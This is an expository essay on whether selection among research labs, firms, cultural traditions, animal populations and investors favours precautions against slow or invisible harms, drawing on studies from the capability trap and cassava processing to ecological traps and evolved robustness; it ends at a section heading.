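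In *Open science and modified funding lotteries*, Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens (2019) tested reforms that journals and funders could introduce while universities continued to hire by number of papers. Awarding grants by lottery did no better in the long run than awarding them to the most prolific laboratories, because a lottery does not offset careless laboratories' advantage in hiring. Publishing negative results helped only if they counted almost as much as positive ones. Better peer review helped only when reviewers caught nearly every error, and even very good reviewers kept false findings out of journals without making laboratories more careful.

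Funding the most rigorous laboratories worked much better, especially when grants were small and laboratories had to keep applying. Funders could also exclude laboratories with a false-positive rate above 30 per cent and choose at random among the rest, which often reduced false discoveries by 60 per cent. But the model assumes that funders know each laboratory's false-positive rate, at least roughly, and that rate is already a much better score than the number of papers.

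### Why prevention earns no credit

The same problem occurs inside companies. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) examines more than a dozen attempts to improve how companies work. In its model, output equals hours worked multiplied by capability, the amount produced per hour. Maintenance, training and removing the causes of defects increase capability, but only after a delay, and capability declines without them.

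A manager who is behind target can raise output immediately by moving people from maintenance to production. Machines do not break down at once, so for a while this appears to do no harm. Then capability falls, output drops below target again, and the manager cuts maintenance further. Repenning and Sterman call this the capability trap. The feedback can also work in the other direction, because fewer breakdowns leave more time for maintenance.

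Experience can make managers more confident in the wrong policy. Suppose a manager thinks workers are lazy and demands six more hours' worth of output from each of them per week. The workers find two of those hours by taking fewer breaks and four by skipping maintenance and training. The manager sees only the extra output, and so overestimates how idle the workers were by a factor of three. When capability later falls, the manager is likely to conclude that the workers have become lazy again.

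Companies then promote the people who rescue late projects and keep failing machines running, and these people tend to favour others like themselves. Managers who prevented emergencies have no comparable evidence of their work. Selection among managers therefore makes a company better at handling emergencies and worse at preventing them.

A supervisor at a car company told Repenning and Sterman that team leaders, who had to produce a set number of packs, kept the line running even if a fifth of the output was defective, because they would miss the target if they stopped to fix the fault. For example, a line that makes 100 units an hour for eight hours, with a fifth of them defective, produces 640 good units a day. A two-hour stop for a repair that reduces defects to 5 per cent would lower that day's total to 570 but raise every later day's to 760. By the end of the second day, the line would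 have made more good units in total than it would have without the repair. But a team leader who must meet each day's target has a reason to put the repair off every day.

In 1991 the chemical company Du Pont found that it spent 10 to 30 per cent more on maintenance, relative to the value of its plants, than the leaders of its industry, yet its plants were in working order 10 to 15 per cent less of the time. Earlier cost cuts had reduced planned maintenance, so mechanics spent their time on breakdowns. A team at Du Pont built a computer model of the problem and turned it into a game in which players ran a plant and saw the effects of their decisions within hours. Maintenance costs fell by an average of 20 per cent in plants that adopted the programme by the end of 1993, and rose by 7 per cent in 23 comparable plants that did not. Du Pont did not assign plants to the programme at random, so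 staff at the plants that joined may already have been keener to improve.

British Petroleum's refinery in Lima, Ohio, began using the game in 1994. Maintenance costs rose by 30 per cent in the first six months, but the managers had seen the same rise in the game and persisted. Pump failures fell from more than 640 in 1991 to 131 in 1998. Even so, the refinery nearly closed before its owner recognised the improvement. BP put it up for sale in January 1996 and a few months later announced that it would close the refinery because no offer was good enough. Another company bought it in 1998.

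### Removing firms before they finish

In *Myopia of Selection*, Levinthal and Posen (2007) simulated what happens when selection acts on firms that are still improving. Each of 200 firms makes 20 yes-or-no choices, such as whether a music player should use flash memory or a disk drive. Half of the choices belong to one part of the business, such as research, and half to another, such as marketing. The value of each choice depends on several others. Over 100 periods, firms try to improve by changing one choice at a time.

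Levinthal and Posen compared four ways of searching. Some firms could evaluate a change before making it and judged it by its effect on the whole company. Others made a change to find out whether it worked, and reversed it if it didn't. A third group let research and marketing search separately at the same time, and a fourth worked only on research until period 30, then started on marketing. Without selection, all four kinds of firm reached the same average performance.

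The researchers then made survival in each period depend on current performance, so that about 95 per cent of firms closed by the end. They compared the survivors with an equal number of firms that would have performed best in period 100 if none had closed. Among firms that evaluated changes in advance for the whole company, 65 per cent of the survivors were not in this best group, compared with 77 per cent among firms that did research first. Random closures would have given about 95 per cent, so selection favoured good firms but still removed most of the best ones.

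Research-first firms were hard to judge early because their later marketing choices disrupted their earlier research choices. At period 15, the correlation between current and final performance was 0.27 for these firms, compared with 0.52 for firms that evaluated changes for the whole company. By the formula for selection on a score, keeping the better half of firms at that point would raise average final performance by about 0.2 standard deviations among research-first firms and 0.4 among the others.

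A single round of closures at period 15, like a venture capitalist's early decision about which start-ups to keep, led to more mistakes than continuous selection. Judging firms on the previous twenty periods as well as the current one also usually led to more mistakes, because most firms had been improving and their older results were a poorer guide to their eventual performance.

In the simulation, research-first firms lost when they competed directly with firms that tried changes blindly, although both kinds would have done equally well in the end. This shows that a strategy can lose simply because its results come late. It does not show selection removing a better strategy, since no strategy had a long-run advantage, but one that was slightly better in the long run could presumably lose in the same way.

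### When a score is good enough

How well a score works depends partly on how often someone checks it against the real outcome. If a shortcut makes the firms that use it grow 5 per cent faster each year, inspectors have to close nearly 5 per cent of those firms each year to stop it spreading. Checks are much rarer in science. Smaldino and McElreath cite an estimate that less than 1 per cent of psychological research is ever replicated.

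Barnett, Zardo and Graves (2018), in *Randomly auditing research labs*, nevertheless found that rare checks could work. They added random audits to Smaldino and McElreath's model and closed any audited laboratory whose false-positive rate was in the worst third. Without audits, false positives rose to their maximum in 99.8 per cent of simulations. Auditing 1.94 per cent of papers prevented this in 95 per cent of simulations. They estimate that this much auditing would cost $15.9 million a year for research funded by the US National Institutes of Health.

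At that rate, auditors inspect only about one laboratory in 50 during its lifetime and close a third of those, which is too few for closures to have much effect. The audits worked mainly because Barnett and colleagues assumed that auditing a laboratory would make its parent and offspring more careful. That improvement comes from learning rather than population selection, and only a trial with real laboratories could show whether it would happen.

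A check also has to come before a harmful practice has spread too far. A practice that grows 10 per cent a year faster than its alternatives can go from 1 per cent of a field to half of it in about 48 years. If the harm takes 50 years to appear, most of the field may depend on the practice by then, and few people may remember how to do without it. Neglected pumps break down much sooner, so a company could remove much of the reward for neglecting them by judging managers over five years instead of one. That change would make little difference to preparations for a crisis that comes twice a century.

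An organisation can avoid the wait by scoring the precaution itself, such as the hours spent on planned maintenance or the number of people in a study. But whoever chooses the score must already know which precautions work. People may also learn to earn the score without taking the precaution. At one company that Repenning and Sterman studied, engineers called the weekly progress review the "liars' club". They overstated their progress and hid known defects, hoping that someone else's defects would be found first.

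## Whether traditions come to guard against invisible harms

Managers can score a precaution only if they already know that it works. Some traditional societies take effective precautions against harms that appear years later, even though people there cannot fully explain the precautions. Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist who studies cultural evolution (how customs and skills change as people pass them on), argues that selection among customs produced them. If he is right, selection has solved the kind of problem that many firms and investors fail to solve.

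Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of Henrich's *The Secret of Our Success* illustrates how much people depend on inherited methods with the example of European explorers, who usually starved when stranded in unfamiliar places, even with plenty of food around them.

### Bitter cassava

Cassava is a starchy root from South America. Its bitter varieties contain linamarin, a compound that releases cyanide when the root's cells break. A large dose causes vomiting and sometimes death within hours. The body can convert small doses into a less poisonous substance, so they may cause no illness for a long time. But the conversion uses up sulphur from dietary protein, and its product interferes with the thyroid gland. People who keep eating badly processed cassava can develop goitre, nerve damage or konzo, a permanent paralysis of the legs.

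Amazonian peoples scrape, grate, soak and boil the roots, then leave them to stand for two days, according to CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation. Scraping removes the peel, which is rich in linamarin. Grating breaks the cells, which lets an enzyme in the root turn linamarin into cyanide. Soaking washes away much of the linamarin and cyanide, and boiling drives off cyanide as a gas. Most of what remains breaks down or escapes during the two days.

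University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?* reproduces Henrich's thought experiment about a mother among the Tukanoans, who live in the north-west Amazon. Tukanoan women spend about a quarter of their day processing manioc. The mother decides the processing is meant to remove the bitter taste, and finds that a much shorter process does that just as well. The shorter process gives her more time for her children, but it makes her family ill years or decades later.

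She could not easily discover the mistake by watching her own household. Suppose the shortcut raises the share of adults who develop a chronic illness over 20 years from 5 to 15 per cent. A family of six adults that took the shortcut would have a 38 per cent chance of having no cases, and one that followed every step would have a 26 per cent chance of having at least one. Someone would need to compare about 140 adults from each kind of household to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

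However, this applies only to part of the process. Cognition and Culture's *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?* points out that the steps that remove most of the cyanide also make the food less bitter and prevent violent sickness, which anyone can notice. Only the last step, letting the pulp stand, removes a residue too small to notice. Even that step may have had a noticeable benefit, because the pulp begins to ferment and families may have liked the taste.

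Cassava's history in Africa supports both sides. Portuguese traders brought the plant there in the sixteenth century, and villagers in what is now the Democratic Republic of Congo came to soak the roots for three days or more. In the 1970s and 1980s, a new road to the capital made it profitable for villagers in the Bandundu region to sell cassava. Some families cut the soaking to about a day, and konzo followed. People drop steps when time becomes valuable, as Henrich's argument predicts. But the villagers had acquired an effective method within about four centuries, either from travellers or by working it out. Selection through the deaths of badly fed families would probably have taken much longer. The harm is also not always slow, since konzo can strike within weeks when people eat a lot of cyanide and little protein.

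### Maize without the lime

Many Native American peoples cooked maize with lime, ash or lye, which are all alkaline. *The evolution of cultural adaptations* (Henrich and Henrich, 2010) cites 1974 research showing that this improves the balance of amino acids and releases niacin, a vitamin that the body cannot otherwise absorb from maize. People who live mainly on untreated maize may develop pellagra, which causes skin sores, diarrhoea, dementia and eventually death.

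Europeans took maize home without the lime treatment. They ground the grain in mills, so they did not need lime to soften it. The Spanish physician Gaspar Casal described pellagra among poor peasants in 1735, and it later became common in northern Italy. In the American South it killed roughly 100,000 people between 1900 and 1940. Many doctors blamed an infection or mouldy grain until Joseph Goldberger, in work that began in 1914, showed that the cause was a poor diet. In 1937 chemists identified the missing nutrient as niacin.

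In the two centuries between Casal and that discovery, selection did not spread the alkali treatment among European peasants, because hardly any European household cooked maize that way to begin with. Even if one household in a hundred had, and had 5 per cent more surviving children as a result, the custom would have taken about 2,300 years to reach half of all households by inheritance alone.

The American custom of treating maize with lime may have spread because it helped cooks, rather than because it prevented pellagra. Lime loosens the kernels' tough skin and makes a dough that holds together, and a cook could see these benefits the same day. Like the anoles' toepads, the treatment had an everyday use that could keep it common whether or not anyone knew it prevented pellagra.

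### Fish that pregnant women avoid

Henrich and Henrich looked for a similar case in three villages on Yasawa Island in Fiji, where reef fish are the main source of protein. Some of these fish contain ciguatera toxins, which come from microscopic algae and build up along the food chain. In a random sample of 60 adults, 58 per cent remembered at least one poisoning. The toxins can also harm a foetus or reach a baby through breast milk.

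More than 87 per cent of mothers said that pregnant women must not eat moray eel, barracuda, rock cod, shark or sea turtle, all of which villagers regularly eat at other times. The researchers then asked 75 women about their 269 pregnancies and any poisonings. The women had a 7 per cent chance of poisoning in an ordinary year. The yearly rate was about 30 per cent lower in the last 28 weeks of pregnancy (4.8 per cent) and about 60 per cent lower while breastfeeding (2.7 per cent).

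This does not prove that the taboos prevented poisonings. Nearly all the women observed them, so there was no comparison group without taboos, and pregnant women may have changed their diets in other ways. *Food Aversions and Cravings during Pregnancy on Yasawa Island, Fiji* (2016) found that most of the foods that disgusted pregnant women there were likely to make pregnancy riskier. But disgust at fish was limited to the first three months, so it cannot explain the lower rates after that.

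The deaths of unprotected babies are unlikely to have spread the taboos by themselves. The women averaged 3.6 pregnancies, or 2.7 years of pregnancy. If the taboos account for the whole difference in poisoning rates, they prevent about one poisoning during pregnancy for every 14 women. Even if every such poisoning ended the pregnancy, women with the taboos would have only about 2 per cent more children. A custom with that advantage that passed only from mother to daughter would take about 5,700 years to spread from 1 per cent of women to half, but people have lived in Fiji for only about 3,000 years. The first settlers may have brought the taboos with them. Protection during breastfeeding would shorten the time needed, but a more realistic death rate would lengthen it greatly.

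Reasoning could have worked much faster. More than half of the adult villagers have had fish poisoning, and the villagers have a name for it. Someone who knows that moray eels sometimes make adults ill can guess that they are bad for a pregnant woman, even without knowing that the toxins reach the foetus.

### Whom people copy

Henrich and Henrich explain the taboos by how people learn. Children first copy their families, which takes little effort, and then adopt different practices from people who seem more successful or knowledgeable. Mistakes would build up over generations if everyone copied only their parents, but the whole population can stay close to the best set of customs if even a small fraction of learners correct what they know by copying better role models.

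The Fijian women's answers fit this account. Most had learned the taboos from mothers, grandmothers or mothers-in-law, but almost a quarter named *yalewa vuku*, or wise women, and almost a third named other elders. Fewer than 5 per cent mentioned their own experience. When the researchers asked villagers to name the wise women, one person received 60 nominations and 111 people received none.

Henrich (2004) had modelled this kind of learning mathematically. In the model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled of *N* people. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few learners get lucky or have a good idea and do better. Average skill then changes in each generation by

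Δz̄ = −*α* + *β*(0.577 + ln *N*)

where *α* measures how much skill copying usually loses and *β* how widely the results vary. If *α* is 5 and *β* is 1, skill rises in a group of 100 and falls in a group of 50. The larger group is more likely to contain someone who improves on the original, and everyone copies that person next.

This requires learners to recognise the best person. If they chose teachers at random, the ln *N* term would disappear, and average skill would fall by 4.4 in each generation, however large the group. People can easily see who catches the most fish, but not which cook's family will have less nerve damage in 20 years, so they have to use a proxy such as age or reputation. In Fiji, older women and those known for their knowledge of medicinal plants received more nominations. Henrich and Henrich acknowledge that the process works only if learners tend to choose women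 with better practices, and they did not measure whether the wise women's own children were healthier.

Learners also have to copy steps whose purpose they don't understand, which children do readily. In a 2005 experiment by Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten, young children copied a demonstrator's pointless taps on a puzzle box even when its transparent sides showed that the taps did nothing, whereas chimpanzees left them out. A child who copies everything will preserve the useful final step in preparing cassava, along with any useless steps added along the way. Social pressure helps too. In *Adaptive Taboos*, the supplement to the Fijian study, women described how angry the community would be with someone who broke a taboo.

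### A wheel that improved without a theory

In 2019 Maxime Derex and colleagues tested whether a device can improve without its users understanding it better. They gave French students a wheel with a movable weight on each of its four spokes and asked them to make it roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. Each student had five attempts, then passed the last two arrangements and their speeds to the next student. After five students, the average speed had risen from about 124 metres an hour to 146, close to the maximum of about 154. Average scores on a ten-question test of how the wheel worked stayed at about 4.5.

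In another 14 chains, students also passed on a written theory, and the wheels improved at about the same rate as in the chains without one. A wheel's speed depends on how close the weights are to the hub and on whether the wheel starts off balance, but only 6 of the 56 students who inherited a theory received one that covered both factors. Those who inherited a theory about one factor mostly tried wheels that fitted it, and understood the other factor worse than students who had received no theory.

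*Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, by researchers who repeated the experiment in France, criticises the test of understanding. Each question offered two wheels and a third option, "no difference", which was always wrong. Students who expected each answer to be right equally often might have chosen it a third of the time, whatever they understood. The researchers built their own wheel, removed that option and used 24 questions. In their chains, understanding increased as the wheels got faster.

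The dispute leaves open how much people usually understand what they are improving. In both experiments, every student learned the wheel's speed within a minute, so neither involved an invisible harm. An experiment would resemble slow cassava poisoning only if it hid the speed until the student had handed the wheel on.

### Competition between groups

Competition between groups can spread useful customs even if no one sees which customs work. *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine* gives the example of a good bookkeeping system, which other groups cannot see and so may never copy. Such a system can still become common if groups without one tend to fail.

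In 1995, Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson used records of warfare in New Guinea to estimate how fast conflict between groups might spread a cultural trait. According to Turchin's summary in *The New Guinea Puzzle*, between 1.6 and 31.3 per cent of clans disappeared in each 25-year generation, depending on the people studied, with a median of 16.7 per cent. Smith (2020), in *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, cites their conclusion that a trait would probably need 500 years or more to spread this way.

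A rough calculation gives a similar figure. Suppose 16.7 per cent of clans without a custom disappear in each generation, clans with it never do, and surviving clans divide to fill the gaps. The custom then spreads from 1 per cent of clans to half in about 630 years. If it reduces a clan's risk of disappearing by only a tenth, the same spread takes about 5,800 years. A safer way of cooking would probably have an even smaller effect on who wins a war.

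The New Guinea records do not show which customs helped clans survive, as Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2003) acknowledge. Most members of a defeated clan also survived and joined other groups, so a clan's disappearance did not necessarily remove its customs. Richerson and colleagues think that newcomers usually adopt local ways, partly because people copy the majority, but Smith finds the evidence for such conformity rather weak. Richerson and colleagues have a better example in the Nuer of southern Sudan, who expanded into Dinka territory. The Nuer's marriage customs tied more people into each tribe, which gave them a direct advantage in battle because they could assemble larger forces.

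Turchin adds that warring clans usually came from the same people. Whole peoples rarely disappeared, and the island still has more than a thousand languages. Neighbouring clans that speak the same language probably prepare food in similar ways, so a war between them would seldom favour one method of cooking over another.

More frequent extinctions would not necessarily help. *Modeling Effects of Local Extinctions on Culture Change and Diversity* simulated customs that have no effect on survival and found that frequent losses of local groups reduced cultural differences and slowed cumulative change. When a group disappears, its inventions can be lost before anyone else has learned them.

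Groups can also copy successful neighbours or attract migrants, which Smith notes can happen faster than conquest. Sometimes they change their own rules. In the 1970s the Turkish fishing village of Alanya was overfishing. After about ten years of trial and error, it settled on a system of fishing rights that made cheating easy to detect. The villagers could see the problem and discuss it, so they did not need competition from other villages.

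### Gwern's objections and the pace of change

Gwern argues in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* that useful knowledge can't build up through selection among whole cultures, because that selection is too weak and customs change too fast. Large cultures usually last for millennia, and their survival has little to do with any one of their thousands of beliefs. Even if one culture replaced another because it knew more about some herb, fashions, stories and foreign influences would soon corrupt that knowledge, and selection could at best restore what was lost.

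Measurements of how fast customs change partly contradict this. *Cultural Phylogenetics of the Tupi Language Family in Lowland South America* used family trees of languages to estimate how often related peoples had changed their customs. Across 48 estimates from other parts of the world, the median was 2.9 changes per 10,000 years, or about one every 3,400 years. The most stable Tupi traits, which included shamanism and warfare, changed about once every 10,000 years.

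At the median rate, about 0.7 per cent of groups would lose a custom each generation. By the damage-and-repair formula used earlier for the firms' crisis habit, a custom that cut a clan's risk of disappearing by a tenth could persist in about 63 per cent of groups. But these estimates are for broad traits. A people can keep its shamans for thousands of years while the shamans' remedies change completely, and Gwern points to how much folk medicine varies over small areas and a few centuries.

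Practical knowledge may be more stable than other customs. *Cultural extinction in evolutionary perspective* cites comparisons in which technology changed more slowly than social arrangements, perhaps because mistakes with technology directly affect survival. Gwern makes a similar distinction between farming and medicine. A farmer sees a harvest every year, and its causes are fairly simple, whereas a healer's patients differ in many ways and most would recover anyway.

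### Why useless remedies spread

In 2009 Mark Tanaka, Jeremy Kendal and Kevin Laland published a model in which people copy remedies they see others using. A useless remedy can spread faster than a good one, because patients who stay ill keep using it longer. For example, if one herb cures a fever in five days and another does nothing for a fever that lasts ten, neighbours see the useless herb being used for twice as long. The good herb spreads faster only if people abandon failing remedies quickly enough or notice who recovers sooner.

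Mícheál de Barra and colleagues compared online reviews of health products with clinical trials and found that reviewers reported much larger benefits than people in the trials had experienced. People with good results appear to be more likely to write about them. Suppose 60 per cent of patients would recover without any treatment. If half of those who recover tell others about the remedy they took, but only a fifth of the other patients do, 79 per cent of the cases that listeners hear about will be successes. Patients who die can't report their results, and managers who study only successful firms similarly miss the ones that failed.

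European doctors bled their patients for more than two thousand years. In the 1830s the Paris physician Pierre Louis compared 77 previously healthy people with pneumonia. Of those first bled in the first four days of illness, 44 per cent died, compared with 25 per cent of those first bled later. Sicker patients may have been treated earlier, so the comparison doesn't measure how many deaths bleeding caused. But it was simple enough that any earlier generation of doctors could have made it. Pneumonia was common, many patients survived, and deaths were easy to see, but doctors lacked a reason to compare patients whose treatment differed.

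Food taboos have a similarly mixed record. On Yasawa, between 13 and 37 per cent of women also avoided harmless foods such as octopus and freshwater eel in pregnancy. Henrich and Henrich suggest that some women had extended the moray taboo to freshwater eels because the two look alike. Women who avoided freshwater eels agreed less with the majority about other foods, which suggests they had received less clear instruction.

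Elsewhere, taboos may do harm. *Food taboo practices among pregnant women in Deder town, Eastern Ethiopia, 2024* cites evidence that avoiding milk, eggs and fruit contributes to undernutrition in mothers and babies. In Indonesian fishing households, *Dietary diversity and fish consumption of mothers and their children* found that 32 per cent of mothers ate fish in the wet season while their young children did not, because the mothers believed that fish caused allergies or stomach upsets. *Food Taboos and Cultural Beliefs Influence Food Choice and Dietary Preferences* reports that some South African women blamed children's ringworm on fish, potatoes or peaches eaten during pregnancy. Nobody has established such a link, but ringworm is common enough to make the belief seem true.

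A taboo that looks harmful may still have a use. *Food taboos during pregnancy*, which compares many cultures, suggests that farming peoples avoid certain foods to keep babies small, since delivering a large baby could be fatal before modern surgery. *Antenatal Food Avoidances in Madagascar Suggest an Evolutionary Link* found that fear of large babies was more common among farmers than fishers and mostly concerned starchy foods. The fishers linked moray eels to witchcraft, but avoiding them may also protect against poisoning. Because researchers can find a hidden benefit after the fact in avoiding almost any food, such explanations need health data like Henrich and Henrich's.

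### The harms within reach

Cassava, maize and reef fish were a threat to people in every generation, so each generation had new chances to learn. Selection among customs also requires households or groups that do things differently, and survivors whom others can copy. Nearly all European maize eaters prepared the grain without lime, so they lacked these differences in practice. Bloodletting met all these conditions and still lasted two thousand years, so selection must also require that people copy those with better results, or that those with worse results die out fast enough to affect which customs last.

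A tradition can still guard against an invisible harm if the safe choice also has a visible benefit, as when removing cassava's bitter taste also removes some of its poison. But visible benefits can also favour the harmful choice. Roman cooks boiled grape juice into syrup in lead pots, and writers on farming recommended lead over copper because it gave a better flavour. Lead poisons people slowly, so cooks had no visible reason to copy households that used copper and made worse syrup.

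People can also pass on a lesson from a disaster that happens too rarely for selection to act on it repeatedly. In 1907 a tsunami killed many people on the Indonesian island of Simeulue. The survivors told their children to run to the hills if the sea drew back after an earthquake, and later generations repeated the story and sang about it. The next great tsunami, in 2004, killed only seven of the island's roughly 78,000 people. One disaster was enough to start the tradition because the survivors had seen what killed their neighbours and could explain how to escape it.

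## What happens to selected competence when conditions change

The rule that saved the people of Simeulue in 2004 would not have helped them against a tsunami that came without an earthquake they could feel. This would be a case of mismatch, in which a selected trait fails because conditions differ from those in which it was selected. Mismatch differs from relaxed selection, which probably made the island quolls lose their fear of predators, because a mismatched trait can be intact and in daily use.

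### Causes and correlations

Two mortgage lenders could both lose very little money for thirty years while lending in different ways. One checks whether each borrower's income covers the repayments. The other lends to anyone who wants to buy a house, because borrowers in trouble have always been able to sell at a profit. The first relies on a cause of repayment, while the second relies on a correlation between buying a house and repaying the loan, which holds only while prices rise. When prices fall, the second lender's losses rise sharply. Until then it probably grows faster, like the careless firms in calm years, so its cheaper practice can displace the safer one during a long stable period.

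Aquatic insects make a mistake like the second lender's. Most find water to lay eggs in by looking for horizontally polarised light, which used to come mainly from water. Robertson, Ostfeld and Keesing (2017), in *Trojan Females and Judas Goats*, explain that asphalt, dark glass and solar panels can polarise light more strongly than water does. Because the insects go by the light and don't test for wetness, they prefer to lay on these surfaces even if there is a river nearby, and the eggs die.

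The difference is one of degree, since checking borrowers' incomes also fails if a recession puts many of them out of work. But a practice that tracks a cause keeps working through changes that leave the cause in place, and those changes can break a practice that relies on a correlation.

### Animals drawn to what harms them

Biologists call a place an ecological trap if animals choose it over better ones because of signs that used to indicate good habitat. *Ecological and evolutionary traps* treats this as one kind of evolutionary trap, a term that covers any decision, including what to eat and whom to mate with.

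Young African penguins, for example, swim to feeding grounds off Namibia and western South Africa where the water is cold and rich in chlorophyll. These conditions used to mean plenty of sardines and anchovies, but overfishing has removed most of the fish. The penguins may find such places by the smell of a gas that plankton release, according to *Important marine areas for endangered African penguins*, and the plankton are still there. *How to disarm an evolutionary trap* (Robertson and Blumstein, 2019) reports that South Africa's penguin population has fallen by 5.6 per cent a year since 1978, a rate that halves it about every 12 years. The trap is only one of the causes of this decline. Experimental fishing bans improved chick survival and raised the population's growth rate by up to 1 per cent a year.

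Traps can greatly reduce an animal's survival or reproduction. Robertson, Ostfeld and Keesing combined the results of 27 papers and found an average reduction of about 1.3 standard deviations. But they searched 594 papers and found 44 that clearly demonstrated a trap, and researchers are more likely to notice severe traps.

Nobody has a reliable figure for how often populations escape traps. Robertson and Blumstein describe escape through learning or evolution as "poorly documented". They found that 53 per cent of species known to be in traps were threatened with extinction, compared with 12 per cent of birds and 41 per cent of amphibians. This could mean that traps endanger species, or just that biologists study rare species more closely. Some populations do adapt, such as red-legged frogs in North America, which evolved over 70 years to avoid an introduced bullfrog that harmed their tadpoles.

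Whether a population escapes an ecological trap may depend on how the trap arose. *How the type of anthropogenic change alters the consequences of ecological traps* uses a model based on the Price equation and finds extinction more likely when people degrade an existing habitat than when they add a new, harmful one. One possible reason is that adding a habitat leaves the old one intact, so animals that still prefer the old one can survive and multiply.

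Learning often fails for the same reasons that long-horizon competence is hard to acquire. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* (2019) gives the example of a frog that lays its eggs in a pond and leaves, so it never finds out that the pond dried up and killed the tadpoles. The paper also points out that some traps allow only one attempt, because the mistake is fatal or the animal makes the choice once in its life.

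### Why speed matters

Suppose the best value of a trait moves steadily, as the best date for laying eggs might in a warming climate. Selection moves the population in the same direction, and does so faster the further behind the population is. If selection and inheritance together close 4 per cent of the gap in each generation, the gap eventually settles at

*L* = *k* / 0.04

where *k* is how far the best value moves per generation. If it moves by 0.02 standard deviations a year, a species that breeds every year settles half a standard deviation behind, which most members can probably survive. For a species with ten-year generations, *k* is 0.2 and the gap would grow towards 5 standard deviations. Such a species would probably die out long before the gap got that large.

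Even rapid evolution can be too slow. *Lethal trap created by adaptive evolutionary response to exotic resource* (Singer and Parmesan, 2018) followed an isolated population of Edith's checkerspot butterflies at Schneider's Meadow in Nevada. The butterflies, which have one generation a year, traditionally laid their eggs on a small native plant, *Collinsia*, which often withered before the caterpillars had finished feeding. Cattle ranching had brought in a European plantain that stayed green longer, and caterpillars survived better on it from the start.

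In 1982 about 7 per cent of the females tested preferred to lay their eggs on plantain. By 1990 about half did, and by 2005 all did. Between 1982 and 1990, the odds of preferring plantain rose by about 38 per cent per generation, compared with 1 per cent for the firms' crisis habit.

In late 2005, after the owner's death, the meadow was sold and the grazing stopped. By March 2007 tall grass surrounded 96 per cent of the plantains. Egg-laying spots on these plants were more than 7°C cooler than on exposed ones, and this butterfly needs warmth. Searches in 2008 found no butterflies. Singer and Parmesan blame the cooling because similar cooling has wiped out other butterflies elsewhere, though they did not observe it killing these. *Collinsia* still grew in the open around the edge of the meadow, and they think the population would probably have survived if some females had still laid eggs on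 it.

They note that this case does not fit the usual definition of a trap, because plantain really was the better plant. Choosing it did improve the butterflies' survival, but only while cattle kept the grass short. The butterflies had taken more than twenty generations to become dependent on plantain and had about two to change back.

### Firms that cannot change

In 1984 the sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued that competition tends to favour organisations that are hard to change. Customers, investors and employees prefer organisations that perform reliably and can account for their decisions. To do both, an organisation has to work in much the same way from one day to the next, which requires settled goals and fixed routines. Those goals and routines also make it resist change. Reorganising is dangerous too, because the organisation gives up working routines before it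 has learned new ones.

Hannan and Freeman defined an organisation as inert if it changes more slowly than its environment, so the same firm might be flexible enough to make bricks but too rigid to make computers.

Selection can favour rigid firms over adaptable ones when upheavals are rare. Suppose 1 per cent of rigid firms fail each year, compared with 3 per cent of adaptable firms, which keep spending money on experiments. New firms copy the survivors. An occasional market upheaval closes 80 per cent of rigid firms but only 20 per cent of adaptable ones. Adaptable firms win in the long run if upheavals come more often than about once every 68 years. If they are rarer, rigid firms take over. Starting from equal numbers, rigid firms would make up nearly 90 per cent of the industry after a century without an upheaval, and the next one would close most of them.

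A firm that meets a strong rival has to improve, which forces the rival to improve in turn. In a 1996 study of banks in Illinois, William Barnett and Morten Hansen found that recent experience of competition made a bank less likely to fail, but experience from the distant past made failure more likely, presumably because the bank was still using lessons that no longer applied.

In 2008 Barnett and Elizabeth Pontikes examined American computer makers. Firms that had survived a lot of competition were stronger in their existing markets. They were also more likely to enter new ones, where their experience made them more likely to fail. Barnett and Pontikes suggest that managers took their firm's record as evidence of general ability, when it was evidence of fitness for one market. However, firms chose their markets, and some may have moved because their old market was already declining.

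### Investors after a change

Lo, who invented Capital Decimation Partners, has proposed a similar theory of investors. According to the efficient markets hypothesis, asset prices respond immediately and correctly to new information. Lo's adaptive markets hypothesis treats this as a special case. In Nautilus' *To Become a Better Investor, Think Like Darwin* (2017), he explains that markets become efficient if conditions are stable and selection among investors has a long time to work. When new technology or new kinds of investor arrive, investors' old habits can start to lose them money. Lo had assumed that markets would keep getting more efficient, but long historical records changed his mind.

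Lo also sees a mismatch between investors' instincts and markets. The fight-or-flight response helps a person attacked in an alley, but it can be a poor guide during a crash. Since many people will panic and sell whatever anyone advises, he suggests a rule that moves money out of shares when prices become unusually volatile and back when volatility falls. He says shares have returned less than average in volatile periods. But that is a past correlation, so on Lo's theory the rule could stop working.

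The adaptive markets hypothesis is hard to test unless someone specifies how fast investors adapt, because both efficient and inefficient prices are consistent with it. Lo describes adaptation as evolution "at the speed of thought", which suggests that investors adapt mostly by learning and imitation. Yan's model of investors with wrong beliefs indicates that selection through losses alone would often be much slower.

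### The case for evolved robustness

In *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*, Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) take almost the opposite view of selection, arguing that evolution is unusually good at preparing organisms for events that nobody could have foreseen. They call this robustness to Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished risks with known odds from uncertainty that nobody can quantify. Their leading example is the zebra mussel, which reached the American Great Lakes from Europe in ships' ballast tanks in the late 1980s and spread rapidly through waters its ancestors had never encountered.

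They attribute this robustness to four features of evolution:

- Lineages have to persist for very long periods, and any that cannot cope with a surprise disappear.
- Life keeps diversifying, so at any time there are many different "bets" on what the future will require.
- Each species' adaptations create new problems for others, which keeps testing them in new ways.
- Evolution can alter any part of an organism, including how it learns.

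On this account, selection also acts on a lineage's ability to produce useful new forms. A species that thrives today but cannot change will eventually die out, however many generations it has lasted.

Lehman and colleagues contrast this with reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding good results. Developers usually assume the program will face the same kinds of situation in use as in training. They also make later rewards count for less. If each step reduces a reward's weight by 1 per cent, a catastrophe a thousand steps away has about 0.004 per cent of the weight of an immediate one. Evolution has no such discount. Developers can train on a wider range of situations, but they have to think of those situations first. Lehman and colleagues call this approach "anticipate-and-train", and evolution's "diversify-and-filter". They believe markets and science work largely by diversify-and-filter,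 and that AI developers could adopt it too.

### Surviving lineages and competent members

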